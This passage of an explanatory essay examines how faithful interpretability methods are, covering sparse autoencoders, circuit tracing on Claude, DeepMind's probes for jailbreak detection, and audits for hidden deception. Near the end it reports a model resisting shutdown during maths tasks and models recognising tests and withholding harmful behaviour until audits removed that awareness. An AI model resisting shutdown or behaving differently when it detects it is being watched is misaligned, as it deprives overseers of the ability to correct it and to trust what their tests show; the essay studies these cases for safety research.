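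As a toy example, suppose $x = (3, 2, 1)$ and two features are active. "Texas" has a value of 2.8 and the direction (1, 0, 0), and "capital" has a value of 1.9 and the direction (0, 1, 0). The reconstruction is (2.8, 1.9, 0) and the error is (0.2, 0.1, 1). The squared error is 1.05, only 7.5% of the squared length of $x$, which is 14, but the third number is lost. If a later layer used that number to detect whether the sentence contained "not", the reconstruction would lose the negation.

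Researchers can put $\hat x$ back into the network in place of $x$ and measure how much worse the model predicts text. If the average loss per token is 2.0 normally, 2.4 with the reconstruction, and 10 with these activations set to zero, the reconstruction recovers 95% of the performance lost by deleting the activations. But the extra loss of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token only $\exp(-0.4) \approx 67\%$ of its earlier probability. The named features account for this weaker model but not for the rest of the original's ability, which depends on the error and has no named features to explain it.

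A good reconstruction also doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the features the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. They could do better or worse on real networks, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the results against.

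### Tracing one answer

A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point but not how the network gets from one point to the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, present Anthropic's method for following a single answer through a language model. Such a model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers called MLPs, which process the information at each token. The method has five steps:

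1. The researchers train a replacement model, in which sparse features imitate the outputs of the MLPs. The attention layers stay as they are.
2. For one prompt, they add the errors back in and fix the proportions in which attention mixes information. The adjusted model then gives exactly the original's output.
3. They draw a graph of how the prompt's words, the active features and the errors affected one another and the answer.
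4. They remove the least influential parts of the graph and group similar features by hand.
5. They change those features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

In step 3, the contribution of feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \times w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the value of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection for this prompt. The contributions add up to the total input of $t$.

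The exact match in step 2 is not evidence of faithfulness, because adding back the errors guarantees it. Without the errors, the largest replacement for an 18-layer test model, which had ten million features, chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded prompts that were very easy for the original or that it got wrong. Even allowing for that selection, the replacement is too inaccurate to substitute for the original, and Rudin's argument against surrogates fully applies to it. The case for the method depends on step 5, which tests the original model.

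Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it output "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The graph also contained a shortcut that bypassed these steps.

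The researchers then suppressed the Dallas features in Claude itself. The Texas features weakened, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

A surrogate that had memorized "Dallas" and "Austin" as a pair would have answered the original prompt correctly, but it would not have predicted "Sacramento" after the swap. The intervention is therefore good evidence that the original model used a Texas step on this prompt.

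The method can also contradict what researchers expect. Lindsey and colleagues thought Claude improvised its rhymes at the end of each line. But when it wrote a couplet ending in "rabbit", features for that word were active at the line break before the second line. Suppressing or replacing such features changed how likely the model was to choose each ending. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

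### How much the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successful ones, and they warn that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The missing part can be the step someone wants explained. Claude was asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, and it chose B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature active on the correct option but didn't show how the model identified that option as correct. That step depended on attention, which the method holds fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention to the graphs.

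When the model refused a request for malware with scrambled spelling, Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the refusal back to its origin, because almost every part of the graph on the scrambled words was an error. They think the errors may have arisen because the prompt was so unlike typical text. Attackers often use unusual prompts, so the explanations may be least complete for the cases that safety researchers most need to understand.

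The interventions are also fairly crude tests. Researchers usually change whole groups of features at once and choose the layers where the change has the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that some of the agreement between the graph and the experiment is automatic, because the procedure holds certain activations at the values the graph implies. They give the most weight to changes in the model's final output, which this problem doesn't affect.

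Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to the original model and the adjusted replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph that is right about a nearby effect can therefore still be wrong about a long chain of effects.

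Feature names add another source of error. For two-digit addition, the researchers could check each feature on all 10,000 possible problems. They found that relying on ordinary text examples had led them to misread some features. For instance, they had thought that one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, but only the mistaken one fits 27 + 58. Few other concepts allow such a complete check.

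### Google DeepMind's test

Even an imperfect explanation can be useful, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful requests. Some of these requests included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's refusals. The final test used jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

For comparison, they trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's activations fitted to labelled examples. The probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single autoencoder feature couldn't separate even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probes on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

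This comparison concerns usefulness more than faithfulness. A linear probe is an interpretable last step applied to uninterpreted activations, so it can detect a harmful request without explaining how the model represents one. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse on the new jailbreaks than probes trained on the original activations. This result does bear on faithfulness, because the reconstruction error seems to have contained information that mattered for the task, like the third number in the toy example.

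The autoencoders did help the researchers find faults in their data, such as formatting differences between harmful and harmless requests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) achieved similar results on that kind of task with simpler methods. In a post about the same research, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness.

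In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that they would make fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They still planned to use the autoencoders as one tool among others, particularly for exploring failures that nobody can explain.

### How much to expect from the field

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott drew a harsher conclusion in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), describing the field's returns over the past decade as "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers spent months finding a group of units involved in one task, but those units accounted for the behaviour less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

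Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone can condense terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. A summary would drop the unusual cases, where many of the risks lie. They would rather study patterns of activity across many units, much as meteorologists study weather without following individual molecules.

This is a strong argument against a short, complete explanation, but it doesn't count against a partial claim such as the Texas step. Their alternative has the faithfulness problem too, because someone still has to name a pattern across thousands of units and test whether the name fits. Their list of failures also includes saliency maps, which don't describe a network's internal steps.

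Nanda has also lowered his expectations, though he still works in the field. He once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. According to Wiblin, he now thinks this probably won't happen, because competition will push companies to deploy human-level systems before researchers can understand them deeply and reliably. He wants interpretability to be one of several imperfect safeguards whose gaps don't all overlap.

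One of his team's investigations needed no special tools. A model working through maths problems had interfered with an attempt to shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, it stopped resisting.

The best reason to keep pursuing the ambitious version is that the modest tools can't provide the assurance people originally wanted from it. A linear probe can find only what someone has collected labelled examples of, whereas circuit tracing revealed the planned rhymes without any. Ameisen and colleagues expect better replacement models to make more behaviour readable, and hope that each investigation will suggest how to improve the methods. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced software that lets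 outsiders take part, using models with public weights. Smith and colleagues concede that it's extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw in autoencoders from a fixable one. The disappointing results of 2025 therefore don't rule out near-complete explanations, but there is little evidence that researchers can produce them.

### A small part with a large effect

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool that finds words connected with a model's internal state. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate

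$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

The fraction measures how much a small change in that layer's activations at token $t$ changes the final layer's activations at the same or a later token $t'$. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Applying $J_\ell$ to a new activation gives a ranking of the words that such an activation generally makes the model more likely to write. A saliency map also uses derivatives, but only for one input.

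When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" ranked highly just before Claude answered. When they swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, Claude answered "rugby".

They then split Claude's representations of various concepts into the part that a few such word directions could express and the rest. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in a typical representation. But swapping that part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

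This finding makes reconstruction error a weaker measure of how much an explanation covers. If 7% of a representation can have most of the influence on an answer, an explanation with a 10% error could leave out nearly everything that matters or almost nothing. For comparison, the largest replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average error of 21.7% on the outputs it imitated.

Because the tool searches for directions that affect words, its success at changing a spoken answer follows partly from its design. A further test removed the strongest directions during other tasks. With the heaviest removal, accuracy on questions that required several unstated steps fell to almost zero, while accuracy on simple classification hardly fell.

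Gurnee and colleagues also used the tool for safety audits. During some tests, it found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in a model's internal state, which suggested that the model had recognized the test. Removing those representations sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the test had missed. In a model trained to write malicious code, the tool found "secretly" and "trick". A developer could run such checks before releasing a model. But the basic tool only detects concepts that fit into a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable.

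### Partial explanations and absent behaviour

A partial explanation can be faithful if it claims no more than the experiments tested. The claim that features for Texas influenced the answer about Dallas remains true even if we understand little about the rest of the network. The broader claim that Claude always works out the state first would need tests on many more prompts, and the shortcut is already evidence against it.

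For particular prompts, researchers can test whether something outside their explanation matters. Gurnee and colleagues again swapped the large remainder of each concept's representation, this time holding the word directions fixed. The remainder's small effect disappeared, so that effect too had passed through the part they had identified. The result covers only the answers they tested, and the model might use the remainder differently on another task.

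A claim that a model will never deceive its users covers every mechanism and every input. Wiblin raised the concern with Nanda that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%. An audit that finds nothing is still some evidence against deception, but how much depends on how likely the audit was to detect it. Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden tendency to deceive, and their tool never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers their estimate to about 1% if the tool would detect such a tendency 90% of the time, but only to about 8% if it would detect it 25% of the time.

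Researchers can estimate the detection rate by training models to misbehave and checking how many they catch. But a tendency that arises by accident may look different inside the network from one that somebody planted, so the estimate could be much too high.

A reader can check all of a small transparent model, so there is no need to estimate a detection rate. The CORELS rule list, for example, has only three conditions, and anyone who reads them can see that it doesn't use race as an input.
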